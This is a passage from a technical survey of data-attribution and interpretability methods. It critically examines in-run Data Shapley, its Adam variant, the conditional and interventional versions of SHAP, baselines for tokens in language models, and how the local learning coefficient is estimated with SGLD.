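The faster calculation, which they call the *ghost dot-product*, avoids forming a separate gradient for each example. Like K-FAC, it relies on the fact that an example's gradient in a linear layer is the outer product of the layer's activations a and output gradients b. The dot product of two such gradients is

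(a₁·a₂)(b₁·b₂)

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two dot products of length 1,000 replace one of length a million. Ordinary training already computes a and b, so adding the validation example to the same backward pass is enough. The second-order formula needs one more backward pass per step.

### Tests on language models

The 2025 version of *Data Shapley in One Training Run* reports experiments with GPT-2 and Pythia-410M. On a single GPU, GPT-2 small processed 76.2 training examples per second in ordinary training. With the ghost method, it processed 70.5 when computing first-order values and 34.4 when computing second-order values. Computing each example's gradient separately reduced these speeds to 4.2 and 1.8. The ghost method was therefore 17 to 19 times as fast as the direct one, although the speedup stated in the paper's text is more than 30 times.

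To test accuracy, Wang and colleagues took one step of a GPT-2 run with a batch of 16 examples and estimated the examples' Shapley values from 1,000 random orders. The first-order values differed from these estimates by about 0.0003 (root mean square), which is hard to judge without knowing how large the values were. But the first-order approximation of the score also had a rank correlation above 0.94 with the actual score, so the formula seems to approximate the Shapley values of the one-step game well. Neither comparison involves retraining, though, and the two-step example shows that even exact in-run values can differ greatly from retraining values.

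To test whether the values help to clean a dataset, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on about 10 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection. About 16% of the training texts had negative second-order values. They removed these texts and trained a new model on the rest, which reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer steps. Filtering by influence functions also helped, but slightly less. Some of the removed text was clearly low quality, and some may just have been unlike the validation set. The result supports using the sign of the values to filter data for a similar model, but it does not test whether individual values have the right size.

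Wang and colleagues also followed the values over the first 10,000 steps, using a mathematical text for validation. Papers from the online repository arXiv received far more credit than their share of the data would suggest. General web pages had positive values for the first few steps, then negative values that approached zero. They infer that the model learns the basics of language from general text early in training, and that such text matters less later. Position in the run is less of a problem here than it was for A and B, because each kind of text contains many examples spread over the run.

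In another test, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rewrite a Wikipedia passage from the training data and used the results as validation texts. They ranked about 320,000 training texts by value for each one. The original passage ranked first for a close paraphrase, and its average rank was 32 for heavily rewritten versions and 142 for texts that only shared its topic. BM25, which measures word overlap, ranked it about 20,900th for the texts that only shared its topic. They argue that data owners may deserve royalties even when a model's output does not resemble their text. However, a high rank shows only that a passage helped more than most others, and the benefit could still be tiny. GPT-4 also wrote the validation texts, so the test measured how much the passage helped GPT-2 predict them, not how it affected anything GPT-2 wrote.

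### Extending the values to Adam

Most language models train with Adam instead of SGD. Adam keeps a running average m of past gradients and a running average v of their squares, and moves the weights by −ηm/(√v + ε), where ε is a small constant. The SGD formula therefore describes steps that an Adam run never took. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, propose a replacement. With the sign chosen so that helpful data have positive values, their formula for example z at step t is

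η ∇L(wₜ)·mₜ/(√vₜ + ε)

As written, this is the first-order effect of an entire Adam update, not of z alone, and the proof simply treats that update as z's marginal contribution. If mₜ and vₜ come from the whole batch, each of the 16 examples in a batch gets full credit for the same step.

The appendix calculates m from the gradient of z alone. With a typical setting, this gives

mₜ = 0.9mₜ₋₁ + 0.1gₜ(z)

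The first term comes from earlier steps and is the same for every example. Suppose the learning rate is 0.01 and that mₜ₋₁, the validation gradient and the denominator are all 1. An example with a gradient of 1 gets a value of 0.010, and an example with a gradient of 0 gets 0.009. The second example changes nothing, so the dummy player axiom requires its value to be 0. The shared term does not affect rankings within a step, but it can affect rankings over a whole run because it differs between steps.

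Subtracting the shared term would isolate each example's immediate effect, which is 0.001 for the first and 0 for the second. But it would leave out most of the first example's effect, because only a tenth of its gradient enters the current update and the rest reaches the weights through the running average in later steps.

Ding and colleagues report a correlation above 0.99 between their values and the changes in loss after explicit one-step Adam updates. But a Pearson correlation does not change when every value shifts by the same amount, so within a step this test cannot detect the shared term. Training with their fast version reached 95% of normal speed. Its values had a correlation of 0.98 with those from the full formula, but only 0.75 in a deliberately difficult test on the first ten steps.

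They also conclude that values computed for SGD are misleading for models trained with Adam, but the strength of the evidence depends on the test. The correlation between the SGD values and the true contributions under Adam is 0.11 in their abstract, 0.74 in the introduction, and 0.84 in a direct comparison within one Adam run. The lowest figure probably comes from comparing separate SGD and Adam runs, whose weights also differed during training.

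When they estimated Shapley values for each optimiser by truncated Monte Carlo sampling, the two sets of values had a correlation of only 0.06. Noise from sampling and training could explain much of this disagreement, as it probably did for Wang and Jia's nearly unrelated Shapley rankings. Comparing two independent sets of Adam values would show how much disagreement comes from noise alone.

Ding and colleagues also removed the lowest-valued examples from 5,000 sentences labelled by sentiment and retrained DistilBERT, a small language model. The table compares its accuracy with its accuracy when examples were removed at random.

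| Share removed | Adam, lowest values | Adam, random | SGD, lowest values | SGD, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 83.9% | 81.3% |
| 20% | 87.2% | 86.8% | 82.3% | 77.1% |
| 30% | 86.8% | 86.0% | 71.2% | 67.6% |

They take the higher accuracies under Adam as evidence that the values should be matched to the optimiser. But the models trained with SGD were also less accurate after random removal, and the SGD values beat random removal by a wider margin than the Adam values did at every share of data removed. Showing that SGD values are a poor guide for Adam would require removing data according to SGD values and then training with Adam.

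### Credit for one run and the worth of data

An in-run value describes how the loss fell during one run. It does not show how the final model would differ without the example. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, study that question by removing an example from the step that used it and letting the rest of the run proceed with the same batches. Removing either A or B in this way leaves w at 0.5 and raises the final loss by 0.094:

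| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| In-run value | 0.375 | 0.094 |
| Shapley value from retraining | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Rise in final loss if removed from this run | 0.094 | 0.094 |

A's in-run value is four times the effect of removing A, because without A, B would have made up most of the difference. Wang, Song and colleagues describe the same pattern in language models, where later examples on a topic reduce the influence of earlier ones. They use unrolled differentiation to approximate the effect of removing an example. For Pythia-410M trained on 1% of the Pile, the average influence on the final model was high very briefly at the start, stayed low for a long middle period, and rose again towards the end.

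In-run values therefore suit questions about a model's history, such as which sources were lowering the loss at a given stage. They are less suitable for pricing data for future training. A and B are identical, so a buyer should pay the same for each, but their in-run values differ fourfold. This does not formally violate the symmetry axiom, because A and B are players in different games. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *The Surprising Amount of Arbitrariness in Shapley-Value Data Valuation*, warn that practitioners' choices outside the learning task can undermine the fairness that Shapley values are supposed to provide. Batch order has a similar effect on the fairness of in-run values.

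Wang and colleagues count stability as an advantage of their method, since the values involve no randomness once the run is fixed. But the method, like MAGIC, removes the noise by defining its target for a single run, including that run's random choices. Wang and colleagues recommend the retraining version for learning algorithms that do not train in steps, for questions about the learning process in general, and for users who do not want to modify their training code. Computing in-run values requires the validation data before training starts, unless the user saves checkpoints and accepts a rougher estimate.

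Averaging in-run values over several runs with different batch orders would reduce the effect of position. Averaged over both orders of A and B, each example's value is 0.234. Ghorbani and Zou's Gradient Shapley similarly averages over random orders. But for a language model, each new order requires another full training run.

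## Shapley values for input features

Shapley values can also divide a single prediction among the features of its input. The model is already trained, the players are features such as an applicant's income and age, and the score of a subset is the model's output when only those features are known. The values add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction.

A trained model takes a number for every feature, so the analyst has to decide what the model would output when some are missing. Retraining on every subset of features is rarely practical. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) proposed using an expected output instead, which is faster. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) used a conditional expectation to define SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), then simplified that expectation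 to make it computable. Other researchers later argued that the simplified quantity, not the conditional expectation, is the right one.

### From a conditional average to a background sample

Let x_S be the values of the known features and X_R the remaining features, which vary at random. Lundberg and Lee's derivation is as follows.

1. Define the score of S as the average output over inputs that share the known values: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S].
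2. Assume that the features are independent. The condition then drops out, leaving v(S) ≈ E[f(x_S, X_R)]. To estimate this, draw the missing features from a background sample, usually rows of training data, whatever the known values are.
3. If one run of the model per subset is all the user can afford, assume that the model is also linear and set the missing features to their means: v(S) ≈ f(x_S, E[X_R]).

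Step 1 gives the *conditional* version of the Shapley value and step 2 the *background-sample* version, which many papers call interventional or marginal.

Suppose that a model computes f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, that x₂ is always an exact copy of x₁, and that both have a mean of zero. For an input where both equal 2, the scores are:

| Known features | Conditional | Background sample |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
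| x₁ | 2 | 2 |
| x₂ | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

The versions differ only when x₂ alone is known. Under the conditional version, x₂ = 2 implies x₁ = 2, so the expected output is 2. Under the background-sample version, x₁ varies as it does in the population, so the average output is 0. Averaged over the two feature orders, the conditional values are 1 for each feature, and the background-sample values are 2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

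### Sampling error in KernelSHAP

*KernelSHAP*, Lundberg and Lee's algorithm for arbitrary models, finds the Shapley values by weighted regression. For M features it chooses the φᵢ that minimise

Σ_S k(S) [v(S) − φ₀ − Σ_{i∈S} φᵢ]², with k(S) = (M − 1) / (C(M, |S|) · |S| · (M − |S|))

The weight is infinite for the empty and full sets, so the fit must be exact there. With ten features, a subset of one has weight 0.1 and a subset of five has weight 0.0014. If every subset is included, the solution equals the Shapley values for v. When there are too many subsets to include, KernelSHAP samples them according to their weights.

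Sampling error comes from sampling subsets and from using a finite background sample. Drawing more subsets does not reduce the error from the background sample if its rows stay the same. Neither source of error explains the difference between the two versions. The duplicate-feature example has only four subsets, so KernelSHAP can use them all, and even with an unlimited background sample it would still give x₂ a value of 0 instead of 1.

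The conditional version can also have a larger sampling error. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (*True to the Model or True to the Data?*, 2020) simulated a linear model with three features and found that estimates of the conditional values converged more slowly as the features became more correlated.

### An error to repair or the right quantity

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, argue that KernelSHAP's independence assumption can lead to very wrong explanations, even for a linear model, because features in observational data are very rarely independent. They defend the conditional expectation because it minimizes squared error when predicting the model's output from the known features alone. They keep KernelSHAP's regression but draw the missing features from an estimated conditional distribution. One method estimates it by fitting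 a Gaussian distribution to the features, and another by giving more weight to training rows whose known features are close to those of the input.

They tested these methods on simulated data. With three Gaussian features and a linear model, KernelSHAP was less accurate than every alternative once the correlation exceeded 0.05. They included every subset in the regression, so subset sampling cannot explain the result. But they measured accuracy as closeness to the exact conditional values, so the test cannot show that the conditional version is preferable.

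Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, take the opposite view, using the duplicate-feature example with binary features. They distinguish a feature of a person from the number entered into the program. Setting some of the program's inputs to chosen values does not change the distribution of the other inputs, however closely the features are related in the world. The formula in step 2 therefore gives the average output exactly, without assuming independence. On this reading, x₂ deserves no credit because changing that input never changes the output. Janzing and colleagues warn that better estimates of the conditional expectation would make SHAP worse.

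They also assume the answer in their experiments, which use linear models and define a feature's true contribution as its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. The background-sample version gives that same quantity for any linear model. The two groups disagree about which quantity to estimate, so measuring errors against either group's target cannot settle the disagreement.

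*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) explains that the Shapley axioms determine how to divide a given set of scores, but not how to obtain those scores from a model. The axioms give no credit to a player who never changes the score, but a feature that the model ignores can still change a conditional score, as x₂ does. In a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of ten features, the conditional version gave credit to the other seven.

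Sundararajan and Najmi also found that the conditional version can give every feature the same value, whatever the model does, when the analyst estimates it directly from the training data. This happens if no other row shares any of the input's exact values. Knowing any one feature then leaves only the input's own row, so whichever feature comes first in an order gets all the credit, and each feature comes first equally often. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would produce this result. Averaging over similar rows avoids it, but the values then depend on how similar the rows have to be.

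Sundararajan and Najmi propose replacing missing features with the values from one chosen *baseline* input, and prove that only this method satisfies a longer list of axioms stated for the model itself. Averaging over randomly drawn baselines gives the background-sample version. The user still has to choose the baseline, and *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes some of the difficulties. An all-zeros baseline depends on what zero means for each feature, and a baseline of averages gives no credit to a feature whose value is average. Sundararajan and Najmi see some advantage in having the choice, because a user explaining a refused loan can give the baseline the same age as the applicant, so that the explanation covers only things the applicant could change.

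Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on whether the question is about the model or the data. To illustrate a question about the model, they consider a loan applicant who wants to lower their predicted risk of default. They trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, ranked each applicant's features by each kind of Shapley value, and set the features to their means one at a time in ranked order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the background-sample ranking. It had to, because in a logistic regression the background-sample value is exactly the change in log-odds from setting a feature to its mean, but that is also the change an applicant would want to know about.

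For a question about the data, Chen and colleagues used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to keep a few genes from each correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values identified more of the 40 than ranking them by background-sample values, because correlated genes that the model had left out still received credit. Background-sample values worked about as well once the Lasso was replaced with an elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the conditional values took six hours.

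Their distinction resolves most of the dispute. Changing x₂ in the program doesn't change the prediction, while learning x₂ reveals the prediction completely. The conditional version correctly measures what learning a feature reveals, and the other version correctly measures the effect of changing it. But neither version shows which features are causes in the world. If x₁ causes the outcome and x₂ is only a copy of x₁, the conditional version still splits the credit equally between them.

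*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists another option, which draws the missing features according to the causal relations among features, and uses "interventional" only for this option. If x₁ causes x₂, setting x₂ leaves x₁ unchanged, and x₁ gets all the credit. If x₂ causes x₁, the two features share the credit. Readers who see "interventional Shapley values" therefore have to check whether the intervention is on the program's inputs or on the world.

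### Manipulation and other objections

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) compares the score each method is supposed to use with the one its algorithm estimates. For KernelSHAP, the stated score is conditional but the estimated one is not. Someone who reads the definition and runs the software can therefore mistake the estimated score for the stated one, an error Sarvet and colleagues call identity slippage. Kumar and colleagues also cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP values represent but relied on them to judge whether a model was ready to deploy.

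They object to both versions. The background-sample version runs the model on inputs that could never occur, such as x₁ = 0.7 with x₂ = 2 in the duplicate-feature example. Training data do not determine how a model behaves on such inputs. The three models below agree whenever x₁ = x₂, so no real input distinguishes them, but their background-sample values for the input (2, 2) are very different:

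| Model | Value of x₁ | Value of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 2 |
| 3x₂ − 2x₁ | −4 | 6 |

The conditional values are 1 and 1 for all three programs. Janzing and colleagues could reply that the programs are different and that the background-sample values correctly describe the difference. That is true, but a dishonest developer can use this sensitivity to control the explanation. Kumar and colleagues report that Slack and others built models that discriminate on a protected feature for realistic inputs but behave differently on the unrealistic inputs that KernelSHAP generates, so the explanations look fair. A larger background sample would not expose the deception, because it would only estimate the manipulated quantity more precisely.

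The conditional version can be manipulated in a different way, because its values depend on which features the analyst includes. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, A and B, each with a mean of zero, and both equal 1 in the input being explained. Each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If the analyst adds a column C that duplicates B and that the model ignores, A's Shapley value rises to 2/3, while B and C get 1/6 each. If B is a sensitive feature such as ethnicity, the redundant column has cut its apparent influence by two thirds without changing any predictions.

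Other problems arise even when the features are independent and the two versions agree. If a model multiplies two features with means of zero, each gets half the output, even if one is 10 and the other 0.1. A Shapley value also does not show which way to change a feature. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a one-feature model, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a standard normal distribution. The average output is 0 and the output at x = 1 is 2, so x has a Shapley value of 2 there. But 2 is the model's maximum output, so raising x further would lower the output even though the Shapley value is positive.

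*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can also be zero for relevant features and nonzero for irrelevant ones. As an example of the first case, suppose a model takes two fair coin tosses and returns 3 for two tails, 1 for two heads and 0 otherwise. Its average output is 1, the same as its output for two heads, so the two coins' Shapley values for that input sum to 0. Because the model treats the coins identically, each gets a value of 0, even though turning over either one would change the output from 1 to 0.

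### Missing tokens in language models

Explaining a prediction with Shapley values requires choosing a baseline and then computing the values. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) notes that most research had focused on the computation. Choosing a baseline is harder for a language model, because the players are the words or tokens of a prompt and there is no average word to replace a missing one.

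*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces each missing word with a mask token. It acknowledges that every masking method has a weakness, but calls this one a clean baseline that does not give the model unfamiliar input. That seems right only for models that have learned to treat the mask as a missing word. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this argument for a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in masked tokens at every position. Autoregressive models, which learn to predict the next token, have no such trained baseline. They have not learned to treat padding tokens or all-zero embeddings as missing information either.

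The scores in that work come from Integrated Gradients, a related method that adds up gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input. The two methods can divide the same total differently. For the output (x₁ + x₂)³, a baseline of zeros and the input (5, 1), Sundararajan and Najmi calculate 180 and 36 with Integrated Gradients, and 170 and 46 with Shapley values. Both methods measure the change from the baseline, so both depend on how the model responds to the baseline.

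The effect of the baseline can be large. Suppose a model scores the sentiment of "The film was not good", and the players are "not" and "good". In one calculation the analyst deletes missing words. In the other, the analyst replaces them with padding, which the model happens to treat as a negative sign:

| Words kept | Score with deletion | Score with padding |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −3 |
| "not" | −1 | −2 |
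| "good" | 3 | −1 |
| Both | −2 | −2 |

"Good" has a value of 1 with either deletion or padding, but "not" has a value of −3 with deletion and 0 with padding. The explanation from padding therefore leaves out the word that reverses the sentence's meaning.

These scores are invented, and the size of the effect in a real model depends on how that model handles the substitutes. An analyst can measure the effect on short prompts, such as one of 12 words, by running all 4,096 subsets with each substitute. Any difference between the resulting values then comes from the substitute, not from sampling.

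Another option is to fill each gap with words that are plausible in context. This is the conditional version again, so words that predict each other share credit. If "San" is missing from "San Francisco", a good filling method will usually restore it, so "San" and "Francisco" would share credit even if the model used only one of them. Neighbouring words often predict each other, so the choice between versions probably matters more for text than for many tables of data.

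*TokenShapley* (2025) avoids having to choose a substitute for removed tokens by changing the model. It measures how much each token of a supplied context contributed to a token of the response, using a nearest-neighbour model built from the context. As in KNN-LM, each stored entry pairs a representation of the preceding text with the next token. Removing a token means removing its entry, and a known algorithm then gives exact Shapley values in polynomial time. However, the values are exact only for the nearest-neighbour model, and the language model that wrote the response may have used the context differently. One could check by removing the highest-scoring tokens and rerunning the language model, but that requires deciding what to put in their place.

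## How the local learning coefficient is estimated

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is a single number for a whole trained network that measures how complex a solution training found, whereas influence functions and Shapley values score individual training examples or input features. It comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which different parameters can produce the same predictions. For example, doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it leaves a network's predictions unchanged. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) adapted Watanabe's coefficient to individual trained networks and proposed an algorithm to estimate it. The conference version appeared in 2025.

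### Volume scaling near a minimum

Let w* be a minimum of the *population loss* L, which is the expected loss on new data from the same source as the training set. Let V(δ) be the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is less than L(w*) + δ. As the tolerance δ goes to zero,

V(δ) ≈ c δ^λ (−log δ)^(m−1)

Here λ is the LLC (and no longer the damping), c is a constant, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. If m is 1, halving a small tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ, so it takes λ more bits to specify a parameter that accurately. In simple cases the coefficient follows directly from the volume:

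| Loss above the minimum | Volume within tolerance δ | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| w² | 2√δ | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 2δ^(1/4) | 1/4 |
| Quadratic, with positive curvature in all d directions | proportional to δ^(d/2) | d/2 |
| w₁²w₂², with both weights between −1 and 1 | 2√δ(2 − log δ) | 1/2, with m = 2 |

The loss w² stays within a tolerance of 0.0001 on an interval of width 0.02, and the loss w⁴ does so on an interval of width 0.2. The third row describes a *regular* model, for which the coefficient is half the number of parameters. The fourth row gives the loss of a linear network with two layers of one weight each, when the correct output is always zero. This network has two parameters, but its coefficient is 1/2 instead of the 1 that a regular model would have.

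The amount of curvature affects only the constant c. At every tolerance, the loss 100w² allows a tenth of the width that w² does, but both have a coefficient of 1/2. For the same reason, the LLC does not change under a smooth, invertible change of parameters, although Hessian-based measures of flatness generally do.

The LLC depends on how the model is built. Lau and colleagues describe a model with one parameter, w, that blends a simple function with weight w⁸ and a random lookup table with weight 1 − w⁸. If the simple function is correct, the best parameter is w = 1 and the coefficient is 1/2. If the table is correct, the best parameter is w = 0 and the coefficient is 1/16. The table is therefore the less complex solution for this model, although it would take far longer to describe.

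Watanabe's original coefficient used the volume over the whole parameter space. This *global* learning coefficient is the smallest of the LLCs at the global minima.

### Free energy and generalisation

In Bayesian statistics, the posterior weights each parameter w in proportion to its prior probability times exp(−nLₙ(w)), where Lₙ is the average loss on n training examples. The *free energy* of a region around w* is minus the logarithm of the total weight in that region, so a region with lower free energy has more posterior probability.

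The LLC enters because only parameters with an excess loss below about 1/n keep much of their weight. Their volume is about n^(−λ), and minus its logarithm is λ log n. To leading order,

free energy ≈ nLₙ(w*) + λ log n

Suppose one region's loss is 0.01 higher than another's, but its LLC is 10 lower. With 1,000 examples, the higher loss adds 10 to its free energy and the lower LLC subtracts 69, so the posterior puts more probability on this simpler region. With 10,000 examples, the figures are 100 and 92, so the posterior puts more probability on the region with the lower loss.

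The global coefficient λ also determines how well a model generalises. Furman and Lau (2024) explain in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* that, when predictions are averaged over the whole posterior, the expected loss on new data exceeds the lowest possible loss by about λ/n. In a regular model, this excess is about d/(2n). Neither result applies directly to a single network trained by gradient descent.

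### An estimate from the average loss

Nobody can measure the volume V(δ) directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Watanabe's alternative is to draw parameters near w* with probability proportional to exp(−nβLₙ(w)), where β is the inverse temperature, and see how far the loss rises on average:

estimate = nβ × (average sampled loss − loss at w*)

To see why this works, suppose that V(δ) is exactly cδ^λ and that the training loss equals the population loss. The excess loss δ of a sampled parameter then has a density proportional to δ^(λ−1) exp(−nβδ). This is a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), and multiplying the mean by nβ gives λ. For the loss w², the mean excess loss is the variance of the samples, 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is 1/2.

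The training loss differs randomly from the population loss, so Watanabe set β to 1/log n. At this temperature, samples spread out until their excess loss is large compared with the random differences. Because nβ still grows with n, the samples concentrate nearer the minimum as the dataset grows. Watanabe proved in 2013 that the resulting estimate is unbiased in the limit of large n. The proof requires exact sampling within a bounded neighbourhood where no parameter has a lower loss than w* and no parameter with the same loss has a lower LLC. It also makes technical assumptions about the model, and Lau and colleagues say it is unclear whether one of these is reasonable for real data.

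Even with exact sampling, the estimate converges slowly as the number of examples, n, grows. According to the expansion that Lau and colleagues give, it can have a random error of order √(λ/(2 log n)), where λ is the LLC. For an LLC of 50, this is about 1.3 with a million examples and 0.95 with a trillion.

### From Watanabe's theorem to SGLD

Confining a sampler to a small ball around w* is difficult in a large network. Lau and colleagues replaced the ball with the Gaussian pull that Bayesian influence functions also use, so the samples come from a distribution proportional to

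exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

where γ is again the localisation strength. Watanabe's theorem no longer applies, because a Gaussian extends over the whole parameter space. Lau and colleagues show that the estimate still converges to a coefficient of this new distribution. That this coefficient equals the LLC for suitable values of γ is only a conjecture, which they say fits all their experiments. It cannot hold for a fixed γ if some distant minimum has a lower loss. The penalty for moving there stays the same as n grows, but the benefit grows with nβ, so the samples eventually belong to the other minimum.

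The minimum of the population loss is also unknown for a trained network, so the analyst uses the trained weights in its place. The same data then determine both the starting point and the estimate.

Lau and colleagues draw the samples by SGLD, starting at w*. Each step is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (ε/2)[nβ∇L_B(wₜ) + γ(wₜ − w*)] + noise

where ε is the step size, L_B is the average loss on a small random batch, and the noise is Gaussian with variance ε for each parameter. After discarding an initial *burn-in* period, they average the batch losses from the remaining steps.

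The factor of ½ and the noise variance matter for the calculations below, because some descriptions of Langevin sampling scale both terms differently. This section follows the pseudocode by Lau and colleagues. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses the same drift of ε/2 and noise variance of ε, but its printed formula adds the gradient and the pull instead of subtracting them. That would move the samples uphill and away from w*, so it must be a misprint. The formula also has γ/2 where γ should be, which makes almost no difference at the small γ used there. Furman and Lau define their distribution with γ‖w − w*‖² but use the update above, which makes the pull half as strong as their definition implies. Values of γ from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

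SGLD does not guarantee that its samples come from the stated distribution. The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA) corrects the error from taking finite steps by randomly rejecting some of them, but deciding which to reject requires computing the loss on the full dataset. SGLD accepts every step, and its small batches add further noise. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) points out that the usual convergence proofs for SGLD do not cover linear networks with two or more layers, because the gradient in these networks grows faster away from the minimum than the proofs allow.

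SGLD can diverge on the loss w⁴, for example. Without noise or the pull toward the starting point, each step multiplies w by 1 − 2εnβw². With ε = 0.00005 and nβ = 30, if |w| is above about 26, each step overshoots 0 and lands farther away on the other side. A chain that starts near 0 is very unlikely to get that far in a few thousand steps. This may be why SGLD can give good local estimates even though it has no global guarantee, but Hitchcock and Hoogland describe its local success as an open theoretical problem.

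### A quadratic example with published settings

Carroll and colleagues estimated LLCs for small transformers, most of them with 2.65 million parameters. They set nβ to 30, γ to 0.01 and ε to 0.00005, and ran eight chains of 4,000 steps each, discarding the first 2,500. Suppose that the loss is quadratic, with curvature a along some direction, and that the gradients are exact. The distribution being sampled is then Gaussian in this direction, with variance 1/k, where k = nβa + γ. At equilibrium, the direction contributes

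½ × nβa/(nβa + γ)

to the estimate. The theoretical contribution is ½ for any positive curvature, so the pull makes flat directions count for less. With these settings its effect is small, and even a direction of curvature 0.01 contributes 0.48.

The length of the chain matters much more. A chain that starts at the minimum has no spread at first, and for small steps its contribution after t steps is the equilibrium value times

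1 − exp(−εkt)

Averaging over steps 2,500 to 4,000 gives:

| Curvature a | LLC | Exact sampling with the pull | SGLD with these settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.495 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.02 |

For the three lower curvatures together, the LLC is 1.5 and the SGLD estimate is 0.71. Running more chains of the same length would reduce the random variation around 0.71 but would not bring the average closer to 1.5. Longer chains would bring it closer, but for a curvature of 0.01 it takes about 190,000 steps to reach 95% of the equilibrium value. In the steepest direction of the same run, the error comes from the step size, which widens the distribution by a factor of 1/(1 − εk/4). The chain diverges if εk exceeds 4.

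With these settings, the samples stay near w* because the chain stops early, and the pull toward w* has hardly any effect. In a direction with no curvature, the pull alone would allow a standard deviation of 10, but 4,000 steps produce only 0.45.

Carroll and colleagues checked whether their chains had settled by comparing the average loss in the first tenth of the retained steps with the average in the last half. The difference was below 2% for 22 of 25 checkpoints. A standard test, the Geweke diagnostic, indicated that most chains were far from convergence, but they disregarded it because the trends it detected were so small. However, the trend can be small even when the estimate is far too low. For example, a network with 100 directions of curvature 1 and 100 of curvature 0.001 has an LLC of 100. With these settings, the estimate would be 49.8, but the early and late averages would differ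 by only 1.8%, because the flat directions have barely begun to contribute.

They also chose the step size by looking for a range over which the estimate hardly changed. In the same example, doubling the step size would raise the estimate only from 49.8 to 50.5. Such a plateau can show that the sampler has settled in the steep directions, but it does not rule out flat directions that the sampler has yet to explore.

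Lau and colleagues also recommend checking how often MALA would have accepted the steps, and keeping this rate between 0.9 and 0.95. They advise increasing the step size if the rate is too low and decreasing it if the rate is too high. This appears to be backwards, since larger steps cause more numerical error and lower the acceptance rate.

### Temperature and negative estimates

In theory, nβ should be set to n/log n, which is about 8.1 million for the 153.6 million sequences on which Carroll and colleagues trained each transformer. They tried to get as close to this as stable sampling allowed, and settled on 30. At this lower setting, the estimate measures volume at a much larger loss tolerance. An estimate of 60 means the sampled losses averaged 2 above the starting loss when nβ is 30, but only 0.000007 above it when nβ is 8.1 million.

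The temperature affects how far from the minimum the samples fall, and the loss can have different shapes at different distances. For example, the loss 0.01w² + w⁴ has an LLC of 1/2 because the quadratic term dominates close to zero. With exact sampling and no term pulling samples toward the minimum, the estimate is 0.499 at nβ = 8.1 million. At nβ = 30 it is 0.26, because most samples fall where the quartic term dominates. Drawing more samples at that temperature would not correct the error, so tuning the temperature changes the quantity being estimated.

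The estimate can also be negative, although an LLC cannot be, if the chain does not start at a minimum. Suppose the loss is ½(w − 0.2)² and the chain starts at w = 0, where the loss is 0.02 above the minimum. At nβ = 30, this difference subtracts 0.6 from a contribution of 0.5, giving an estimate of −0.1. At nβ = 8.1 million, the estimate would be about −160,000. The theoretical temperature is therefore usable only when training has ended extremely close to a minimum, which helps to explain why analysts choose a much lower nβ.

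Lau and colleagues suggest smaller steps, shorter chains or a stronger pull when estimates are negative. They warn that with smaller steps or shorter chains the chain may explore too little, and that a stronger pull may obscure the shape of the loss. For an MNIST network they used γ = 100 with β = 1/log n, which makes nβ about 5,450. With these settings, a direction of curvature 0.01 would contribute only 0.18 to the estimate at equilibrium. In their experiments with ResNet-18, an image classifier, they removed negative and divergent estimates by hand and said that these were too rare to change the curves.

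### Tests on deep linear networks

The true LLC is unknown for almost all networks, but an exact formula exists for *deep linear networks*, which multiply their input by several weight matrices in turn with no nonlinearity in between. Such a network computes the same functions as a single matrix, but its loss has a much more complicated shape. Miki Aoyagi derived the global learning coefficient for these networks in 2024.

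A network with two layers, each a 10 × 10 matrix, has 200 parameters, so a regular model of the same size would have a learning coefficient of 100. When the correct function is a matrix of rank 5, Aoyagi's formula gives the network a coefficient of 47. A single layer that learns the same function has a coefficient of 50, so adding the second layer doubles the number of parameters but slightly lowers the coefficient.

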